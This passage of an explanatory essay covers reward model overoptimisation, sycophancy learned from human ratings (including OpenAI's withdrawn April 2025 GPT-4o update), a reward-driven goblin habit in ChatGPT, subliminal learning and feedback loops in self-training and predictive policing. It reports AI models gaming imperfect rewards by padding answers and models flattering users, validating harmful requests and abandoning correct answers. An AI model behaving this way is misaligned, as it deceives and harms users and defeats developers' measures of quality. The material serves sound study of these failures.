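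Kwa and colleagues also proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty on KL divergence lets true quality rise without limit. Yet Gao's gold scores fell. Kwa and colleagues think this was most likely because the errors weren't independent of quality, and the features that earned answers undeserved points also made them worse. They acknowledge that Gao's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search might have found extreme scores in those too.

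### Length as a learned mistake

Length, for example, can earn an answer undeserved points. Suppose raters compare answers of 50 to 300 words and usually prefer the longer one because it contains more information. A reward model could fit their choices well by adding one point for every 100 words. A 300-word answer would then score 2.5 points higher than a 50-word one, which corresponds to a 92% chance that people prefer it. But a 2,000-word answer would score 17 points higher than the 300-word one, even if the last 1,700 words were padding.

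This mistake combines two of the mechanisms above. It is extremal because the rule worked for the lengths in the training data but fails at much greater lengths. It is also causal because the raters wanted information, and a chatbot can add words without adding information. Gao and colleagues report that, in other experiments with InstructGPT, optimised chatbots wrote very long answers where a short one would have been better.

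In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that writing more, or more politely, is easier for a model than reasoning better, so optimisation tends to produce longer or more polite answers instead. A later section describes a deployed model in which a reward for playful style had a similar effect. Limited capacity seems to make the problem worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, smaller models relied more heavily on length, as did models kept close to their starting point.

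In the same study, correcting the objective for length changed the trade-off between distance and quality but did not relieve overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. This may be because length was only the easiest of many features to exploit, so penalising it led the model to exploit others.

### Penalties and early stopping

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model is based on KL divergence. In Gao's experiments, this penalty made the chatbot stop drifting sooner but did not change the gold score at a given distance. It raised the proxy's score at that distance, which made the proxy more misleading. The researchers caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. Kwa and colleagues conclude from their proofs that the penalty alone can't explain why preference training has worked as well as it has.

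If a penalty works like early stopping, a developer could instead stop at the peak of the gold score, but finding that peak requires the gold score. It was always available in the experiment. A developer who has only the proxy sees a score that keeps going up. Aouad's rule of setting the KL limit by the logarithm of the number of comparisons gives some guidance without a gold score, but it is approximate and gives only the rate at which the limit should grow. The developer would still have to find the right starting value for a particular model and set of questions.

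### Several reward models, or new ones

Another approach is to train several reward models and be cautious where they disagree. Suppose three of them give a rambling answer 6, 5 and 1 points, and all three give a plain answer 3. The rambling answer wins on average score, 4 to 3. If the developer uses the lowest score instead, the plain answer wins, 3 to 1. This helps only with mistakes that the models don't share. If the raters favoured long answers, every reward model trained on their choices may overvalue length.

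Research on such ensembles fits this expectation. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and others whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". They also list 2025 work by Huang and others among the cautious methods that can reduce the damage. These methods lower the score of any answer about which the data provide little information. Zhu and others proved in 2023 that a chatbot trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail where one trained on a deliberately pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the relevant answers well enough.

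Collecting fresh judgements addresses the problem more directly. After some training, people compare the chatbot's new answers and the developer trains a new reward model on the results, so those answers are no longer unfamiliar. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If $k$ reward models each cover a distance of $d/k$, and each starts afresh with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the total is

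$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d\log k.$$

The last term is the gain from the fresh judgements. By this formula, four rounds would move the peak four times as far out and make it four times as high. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down when the rounds become very short. They did not test the prediction. The gain comes entirely from the $\beta$ term, so new judgements would not remove the ordinary noise that makes every reward model too optimistic.

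### Is the proxy itself at fault?

Wang and colleagues offer a general explanation, which they call the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Because a reward model compresses many considerations into one score, very different answers, such as a valid proof and a convincing fake, can get the same score. Optimisation then pushes the chatbot towards whichever is easier to produce. The hypothesis also holds that chatbots and reward models adapt to each other during training and may come to share blind spots.

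Gao's results support part of this. Larger reward models, which can presumably represent more of what matters, were harder to overoptimise. But overoptimisation happened even though the experiments kept each reward model fixed, so it doesn't require mutual adaptation. Using a single score can't be the whole problem either, since Wang and colleagues also write the developers' true objective as a single number, $r^*$. The damage comes from the features that are lost in producing the score. So far the hypothesis is more useful for organising known failures than for predicting how large a new one will be.

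In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Neth asks whether proxies are to blame at all. He starts from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof, described in the previous section, that maximising an incomplete proxy drives everything it omits to its minimum. He points out that this need not leave anyone worse off, since even an incomplete proxy can do more good than harm.

In his example, the value of a world is its happiness plus its beauty, and resources are limited so that $2^{\text{happiness}} + 2^{\text{beauty}}$ can't exceed 20. A planner who maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss if the world began with 3 units of each, for a total of 6, but a gain if it began with 2 of each, for a total of 4. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64, so the proxy falls about 2.4 short. If measuring beauty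 and taking it into account would use up more value than that, the planner would do better to use the proxy.

Neth then gives a condition under which maximising the proxy does end in harm. The proxy must omit something that is not already at its minimum, and every possible world in which that thing is at its minimum must be worse than the present one. He finds this condition plausible for many real goals, so proxies can still be harmful, but he attributes the harm to maximising a fixed proxy without limit. His result concerns only the long run and doesn't predict when the harm will begin. Gao's curves estimate that point for one kind of system.

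His preferred remedy is to optimise the best proxy available, stop when things start to get worse, then look for a better proxy. This requires knowing reliably whether true value is rising or falling, but not measuring it exactly. In the experiments, the gold model provided that information. A company training a real chatbot has to get it from people, who can prefer answers that are bad for them.

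## Human raters' bias and the flattery of GPT-4o

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. Part of the cause was probably a new reward based on users' ratings. People like being agreed with, so they rated agreeable responses more highly. Training treated those ratings as a measure of quality, and the model learned to agree more.

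### What OpenAI changed and what its tests missed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains each update on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

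Besides complimenting users, the new version of GPT-4o validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts.

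That approval was weak evidence that the update was safe, because thumbs-up ratings and user trials both measure whether people like the answers. A model that has learned to please people too much will do well on both.

The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI later added sycophancy tests to its release process, said that behaviour problems could now block a launch even when user trials looked good, and planned to try some updates on volunteers first. It did not publish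 the weight of the thumbs signal or separate tests of the update's changes, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

### What human ratings reward

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere had found a similar bias in preference data two years earlier. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on four tasks.

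| What the user did | How the assistants responded |
|---|---|
| Claimed to like or dislike a text, then asked for feedback | Gave more positive feedback on liked texts and more negative feedback on disliked ones |
| Replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Sometimes replaced correct answers with wrong ones; Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions |
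| Tentatively suggested a wrong answer | Became less accurate, by up to 27% for Llama 2 |
| Credited a famous poem to the wrong poet | Often repeated the error, even though they could name the real author |

To test whether human ratings encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful one. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted the crowdworkers' choices for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

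Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the best. Truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, which seems too little to explain an assistant that gives in to the user on nearly every question.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

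Suppose raters compare an accurate answer with one that agrees with a user's mistake, and choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. By the usual formula for reward models, the agreeing answer scores $\log(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$ points higher than the accurate one. A chatbot that imitated the raters' choices would agree 55% of the time. Reinforcement learning instead trains the chatbot to maximize its average reward. Without other constraints, the best policy is to agree every time, because agreeing always scores 0.20 points higher.

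In practice the usual penalty for drift limits this. Wang and colleagues write it as a multiple of the KL divergence, subtracted from the average reward. Let $\lambda$ be that multiple, $a_0$ the starting chance of agreeing and $a$ the chance after training. With only these two possible answers, the objective is

$$0.20\,a - \lambda\left[a\log\frac{a}{a_0} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-a_0}\right].$$

Setting its slope to zero gives

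$$\frac{a}{1-a} = \frac{a_0}{1-a_0}\; e^{0.20/\lambda}.$$

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Agrees after training, if it began at 50% | Agrees after training, if it began at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 65% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 93% |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The raters' preference is the same in every row, and only the strength of the penalty changes. When the penalty is weak, even a chatbot that rarely agreed at first ends up agreeing nearly always. The photograph labeller exaggerated the patterns in its data for a similar reason.

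Training would amplify a slight preference for accuracy in the same way. If raters chose the accurate answer 55% of the time, a penalty of 0.05 would produce a chatbot that was accurate in 98% of these cases. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because comparisons cannot distinguish a better answer from a more agreeable one. The example suggests that this claim is too strong, since data from raters who favor accuracy would push the chatbot towards it.

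Preference training can make a model more sycophantic even if raters don't like agreement for its own sake. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this amplification, and *Via Negativa* summarises the mechanism as a correlation. If the starting model's agreeing answers tend to earn more reward than its other answers, training strengthens the tendency to agree. The agreeing answers could earn more reward merely because they were more fluent.

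A small change in how developers combine rewards can also have a large effect. Suppose a company's primary signal scores the accurate answer 0.3 points higher than the agreeing one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the agreeing answer 0.5 points higher. If the ratings have a quarter of the total weight, the accurate answer leads by 0.1 points. If they have half, the agreeing answer leads by 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.05$ and a chatbot that starts out equally likely to give either answer, this change in weight raises the rate of agreement from 12% to 88%, though neither signal has changed. These numbers are invented, but they show how adding a useful signal could have had the effect OpenAI described.

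Real preference models reward many things besides agreement, so optimising for their scores has less predictable results. Sharma and colleagues used the preference model from Claude 2's training to choose the best of up to 32 answers. This reduced two kinds of sycophancy: adopting a user's wrong answer and repeating a user's wrong attribution. But the chosen answers were still more sycophantic than those the same model chose when the conversation also included a request for truthful responses. Biased feedback and repeated misattributions increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

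The researchers also listed 266 misconceptions and compared sycophantic replies with truthful ones. The preference model scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also chose the truthful reply less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the mistaken beliefs and could not look anything up, so some of their errors must have come from being persuaded. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts.

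### When agreement is right

When a user correctly says that whales are mammals, raters who prefer the answer that agrees are rewarding accuracy. A study that counts every agreement as sycophancy will overstate their bias. To avoid this, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether each user's claim deserves agreement before grading the answers. The model's labels matched the majority view of three human judges on 92% of a test set.

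The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one. In Anthropic's data, crowdworkers chose answers as if they had made the requests themselves. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public voted on answers to their own questions. Community Alignment collected choices from annotators in five countries.

| User's claim | Anthropic data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
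|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct claims about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters' overall preference for agreement is modest, and much of it occurs in cases where agreeing is correct. But Chatbot Arena users strongly preferred responses that agreed with invalid claims about morals and relationships. Of the three sources, these votes are the most like ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the voters are judging answers to their own questions. Human raters' bias therefore depends a good deal on who they are and what the developer asks them to do.

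Even appropriate ratings could train a model to agree too readily. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most user claims in the data are correct, the model may learn that agreement earns reward in general. It would then use agreement as a shortcut, like the metal token on the X-rays, even when a user was wrong. They recommend checking the data for this pattern and giving more weight to cases that call for correction.

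Replacing the raters with a language model doesn't necessarily help. The researchers picked values such as empathy and supportiveness that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy, then trained Llama 3.2 3B with judges told either to emphasise or to suppress them. Emphasis raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points compared with suppression. Values picked at random had effects in both directions, so the increase came from how the developer described good behaviour, not from using an AI judge as such.

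The largest effect came after training, when putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. Conversations with a different user also raised it, while long analytical text slightly lowered it. OpenAI had already found in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

### Sycophancy before preference training

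Chatbots also learn to agree with users from the text and example answers they are trained on. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning, and inferred that earlier training had probably contributed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tracked three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, through each stage of training. The table gives their average rates of sycophancy.

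| Test | After pretraining | After example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer after rebuttals | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% |
| Siding with the user's opinion, given two options | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Social sycophancy, such as validating the user or avoiding direct guidance | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training text may matter more than human preferences. They also found a direction in each model's internal numbers that was associated with sycophancy, and the datasets that activated it most strongly were collections of example answers.

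Human raters may still be partly responsible. Chatbots wrote most of the example answers for Tülu 3, one of the three models. If those chatbots had been through preference training, Tülu 3 could have learned human preferences from their answers, and the study would count that influence as part of the earlier stage.

Different kinds of agreement may also have different origins. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions, sometimes preceded by a claim such as "I think the answer is B". They measured how far the model favoured its own answer over the suggested one (its lead) and how much the claim reduced that lead. If a claim reduces the lead by 2 points, a model with a lead of 1 will switch answers and a model with a lead of 3 won't, although the claim has influenced both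 equally.

Every model gave weight to claims right after pretraining, and a professor's claim moved it more than an unreliable stranger's. This is sensible to learn from text, where an expert's statement is usually better evidence. Later training mostly kept the same ranking of sources but widened the lead of the models' preferred answers, so the models switched answers less often without necessarily giving the claims less weight.

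The results were different when users objected to an answer during a conversation. When the user replied only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", models fresh from pretraining mostly kept their correct answers, but all the later versions gave in more often than the pretrained models they came from. When the user suggested another answer, OLMo-2 switched on every question it had been surest about, so it was complying with the objection instead of weighing it as evidence. In Tülu 3, however, the tendency to give in peaked after training on example answers, and preference training reduced it.

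These results seem to conflict with Yang's finding that models often abandoned their answers after pretraining. One likely reason is that Yang's rebuttals grew more elaborate and included justifications and citations, whereas Yao's objection gave the models no reason to change their answers. Both teams used mostly small models and short tests, so neither result establishes how much each training stage contributes in a large commercial chatbot.

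### What flattery does to users

In March 2026 a Stanford team led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky published a study in *Science* on chatbots validating what people have done. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, on requests for advice. One request came from someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. People on Reddit said the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up.

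The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and in 47% of descriptions of harmful acts such as forging a signature. It isn't clear whether the 49% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, argues that it must be percentage points because press reports put the human rate at 39%. The models' average would then be about 88%, whereas a relative increase would put it at about 58%. Lee relies on news coverage, so this argument is only a reason to treat the 49% figure with caution.

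The team also ran experiments with 2,405 people. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) reports that in one of them, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either an affirming or a non-affirming chatbot. A single conversation with the affirming version left people more convinced that they were right. Across the experiments, willingness to apologise or repair the relationship fell by up to 28%. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* reports that making the chatbot's tone more neutral while keeping the content didn't help, so the harm didn't come from its warm tone.

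*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the team's earlier draft, offers a possible explanation. The sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Yet participants rated these answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured intentions after one exchange, so they don't show how often chatbots damage friendships. But they show that training on immediate approval can reward advice that makes people less willing to make peace.

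### Separating what people want from how they err

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a better algorithm can't work out what people really want from their behaviour alone if their choices may include mistakes. For example, if a rater always chooses the answer that agrees with the user, an algorithm can't tell from those choices alone whether the rater really prefers agreement or is biased towards it.

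| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|
| Accurate answers | Mistakes agreement for accuracy |
| Agreeing answers | Picks what they want |
| Disagreeing answers | Always picks the opposite of what they want |
| Nothing in particular | Picks agreeing answers out of habit |

All four explanations predict the same choices. The paper models a person's behaviour as $\pi = p(R)$, where $R$ is a reward function that describes what the person wants and $p$ is a "planner", the process, including any biases, that turns those wants into actions. An observer sees only $\pi$. For any $R$, at least one planner produces the observed behaviour, because a planner can ignore $R$ and always act as the person did. More observations can't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

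When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, so an explanation can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. But a few extra lines of program turn that description into an absurd explanation, such as a person who wants nothing and acts by fixed rules, or one who wants to take exactly the actions they took. Such explanations are therefore among the simplest.

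Simplicity can't even settle whether a person wants something or its opposite. Define a reversed planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

so a person who pursues their goals fairly well behaves exactly like one with the opposite goals who pursues them perversely. Reversing both signs adds almost nothing to the program's length.

The sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias acts and when. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it. Their other results also depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, since one could invent a language that gives any chosen explanation a very short name.

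The paper suggests that the task may still be possible with enough data and a few modest assumptions beyond simplicity. People routinely judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and their judgments often agree, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind. Earlier researchers had inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, by specifying in advance what form the bias could take.

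A simple assumption about raters could work in the same way, namely that checking the facts removes their mistakes and leaves their wishes unchanged. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time from memory, but 40% when they can check the facts. Under this assumption, they prefer accuracy, and a reward model should give the agreeing answer a score of $\log(0.40/0.60) \approx -0.41$ relative to the accurate one, instead of $+0.20$. The difference of 0.61 is the bias. Ordinary preference training makes the less plausible assumption that raters' errors are random, so it counts any consistent bias as something they want.

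Fact-checking won't help as much with advice about a quarrel, where the user may enjoy hearing that they were right. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out that what people say they want from AI may differ from what they prefer while using it. A developer could ask users to rate the advice again a month later, when they know whether it helped. OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction assumes that the later judgement is closer to what people want. That seems reasonable for someone deciding whether to apologise to a friend, but the ratings can't show that it is true.

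## How a reward for playful style spread mentions of goblins

ChatGPT used to offer a choice of personalities, and OpenAI trained one of them, "Nerdy", with a reward for playful style. That reward also favoured answers that mentioned goblins. Mentions of goblins then appeared in answers without the Nerdy personality, and in a later model that never offered it. The main source is OpenAI's own account, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), whose figures outsiders can't check.

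### How OpenAI traced the habit

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that the words were especially common in answers to users who had chosen the Nerdy personality.

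Nerdy answers were 2.5% of all ChatGPT answers but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of answers contained the remaining 33.3%. The rate per answer was therefore about 78 times as high with Nerdy as without it:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

The instruction for "playful use of language" in the personality's system prompt could explain part of this gap without any training. But mentions had been increasing from model to model, so OpenAI suspected the training too. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it was higher for the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

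Because the comparison was between answers to the same task, differences between tasks can't explain why answers that mentioned goblins scored higher. Those answers may also have been more playful in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the word itself raised the scores. Training would reinforce the word in either case. OpenAI did not say how much higher the scores were.

### Why the habit spread beyond Nerdy

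OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as mentions of goblins increased during training in responses with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without it.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer mentions a goblin, and let $N$ be 1 with the Nerdy prompt and 0 without it:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + cN$$

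The number $b$ affects every answer, and $c$ affects only Nerdy ones. A reward for goblins in Nerdy answers raises the sum $b + c$. Raising either number has the same effect on the sum, so training in small steps raises both by the same amount. Suppose training multiplies the odds of a goblin in Nerdy answers by 16, with a factor of 4 from each number. The odds in all other answers then rise fourfold, although none of those answers earned the reward.

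If the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, almost all the change must have been in the shared part, $b$. The ratio between the two rates would then be nearly unchanged, so the 78-fold gap would have to come from something else, such as the prompt's request for playful language.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran an outside test of this kind of spread in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained two small open models on example answers that all included the word "goblin", using a separate copy for each of 15 system prompts, then tested each copy under the other prompts. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. After training with some other prompts, it appeared mostly under the prompt used in training.

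The researchers attribute this to how close each prompt is to the model's default persona, the way it behaves with no special instructions. They measured closeness by comparing the model's internal numbers under each prompt with those under no system prompt. Across goblins and three other behaviours, prompts further from the default tended to contain a behaviour better, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

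Zhao and colleagues also changed this distance directly, by first training a model to answer under a playful prompt as it would under no prompt. Training it to mention goblins under the playful prompt then affected its answers under other prompts somewhat more. The gap between the goblin rate under the playful prompt and the average rate under other prompts fell from 61.9 percentage points to 51.3. For sycophancy, the gap fell from 26.0 points to 5.6. These tests used example answers, whereas OpenAI had used a reward, so the results support the general mechanism but can't show how far the effects of the Nerdy reward should have spread. A later section covers a more serious case, in which learning to cheat changes a model's other behaviour.

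### How the habit reached the next model

Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for further training. When OpenAI searched the training examples for GPT-5.5, it found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction, which appeared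 twice in the prompt, was public before the company explained it. OpenAI did not say how much the example answers and any remaining use of the reward each contributed to GPT-5.5's mentions of goblins.

The loop can be written as a recurrence. Let $x_t$ be the share of model $t$'s answers that mention a goblin. A share $s$ of the next model's training examples comes from model $t$, and the rest comes from outside, where the rate is $h$. Let $g$ be the factor by which selection and training change the rate in the reused answers. Then, while mentions are fairly rare,

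$$x_{t+1} = s\,g\,x_t + (1-s)\,h.$$

If $sg$ is below 1, the rate settles at $(1-s)h/(1-sg)$. If $sg$ is above 1, the rate keeps growing until goblins are so common that the formula no longer holds. The table starts from a model that mentions goblins in 4% of answers, with an outside rate of 0.1%.

| Reused share $s$ | Factor $g$ | First new model | Third new model | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
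| 0.5 | 1 | 2.05% | 0.59% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.05% | 1.80% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 4.82% | 6.98% | Keeps growing |

In the first row, nothing favours goblins any more, but the next model still mentions them about twenty times as often as the outside text does. Removing a reward therefore doesn't end the habit immediately. Filtering lowers $g$. In the last row, deleting half the reused answers that mention goblins would reduce $sg$ from 1.2 to 0.6, and the habit would fade.

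### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A filter for particular words may miss part of what a model passes on. In a study of what they called subliminal learning, Cloud and others (2025) prompted a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often.

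Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* and found the effect fragile. LoRA takes less compute than training the whole model because it leaves the model's own weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. Before training, a Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Afterwards, it did so in up to 50.4% when tested with the system prompt from its training, but in no more than 13.1% without a system prompt.

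Researchers also disagree about when this transfer can occur. According to *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), Cloud and others attributed it to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang and Anand found transfer between models with different starting weights, training texts, sizes and architectures. In one of their set-ups, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each word. Leaving out the animal words reduced the transfer, but didn't eliminate it when the teacher and student were copies of the same model. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that transfer grew stronger with more teacher-made data.

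The example answers contained the word "goblin", so filtering for it would probably block the main way the mentions spread. These experiments suggest that the mentions might still spread in other ways, though nobody has reported testing that on the goblin data.

### Social bias in models trained on their own text

The same loop can carry social bias. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies, split equally among 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, which became the next training set, and the researchers repeated this for five rounds. In "seeded" runs, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, and in "few-shot" runs it wrote a new one from three real examples. Some runs kept training the same model, while others trained a fresh copy each round.

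To measure bias, the researchers had the model read real biographies it hadn't trained on and choose between the correct profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. They compared its accuracy for men and women in each of 28 professions and took the root mean square of the differences as the overall gap. After the first training on human text, the gap was 13.2 percentage points, and the model scored 42.1% on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

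| Later training | Largest gap | Final gap | Final MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 12.6 | 12.6 | 34.6% |
| Seeded, same model | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Few-shot, same model | 18.8 | 13.5 | 24.6% |
| Seeded, fresh copy | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Few-shot, fresh copy | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37.3% |

The gap grew in every run on synthetic text, but not in the run on human text. Nurses were an extreme case. In the seeded run that kept the same model, the model recognised male nurses 9 points less often than female nurses at first, and 43 points less often by the end.

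Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of a failing model appear. The runs with fresh copies support this best, because their MMLU scores fell by only 3 to 5 points. Scores fell further in the other runs, but so did the score of the model trained only on human text, so repeated training on biographies probably caused much of the decline. The few-shot run that kept training the same model ended with a gap close to its starting size, but by then its MMLU score was no better than guessing.

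The results are weaker evidence that bias compounds from round to round. With fresh copies, the seeded gap jumped to 17.5 in the first round, then rose and fell, ending at 17.9. The gap seems to have settled at a higher level rather than kept growing. The study reported no margins of error and used one very small model, so larger models may behave differently.

### Patrols that create their own records

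A prediction can also affect which events people record. Lum and Isaac studied this in *To predict and serve?* (2016), using drug crime in Oakland, California. Police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, while estimates from a national health survey suggested that drug use was fairly even across areas. The researchers gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, which sold crime predictions to police. The algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people.

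They then simulated a year in which police found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. Those extra records went into the next day's predictions, and the algorithm became increasingly confident that crime was concentrated in the places it had already chosen.

The Markup (2021) points out that this was a simulation, not a study of PredPol's actual predictions. It also reports that PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles and found about the same arrest rates for people of colour whether software or human analysts chose the locations. PredPol said it left drug crimes out of its predictions because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*.

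In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues proved that such a loop can run away even if police accurately record everything they see. In their model, an officer visits one of two districts each day, choosing in proportion to the crimes on record. A visit to district A finds a crime 10% of the time, and a visit to district B 11% of the time. If visits start equal, new records favour B by 11 to 10. Once visits follow that ratio, new records favour B by 121 to 100. The ratio of new records in B to those in A is always 1.1 times the ratio of visits, so B's share of visits keeps growing, and in the long run every patrol goes to B.

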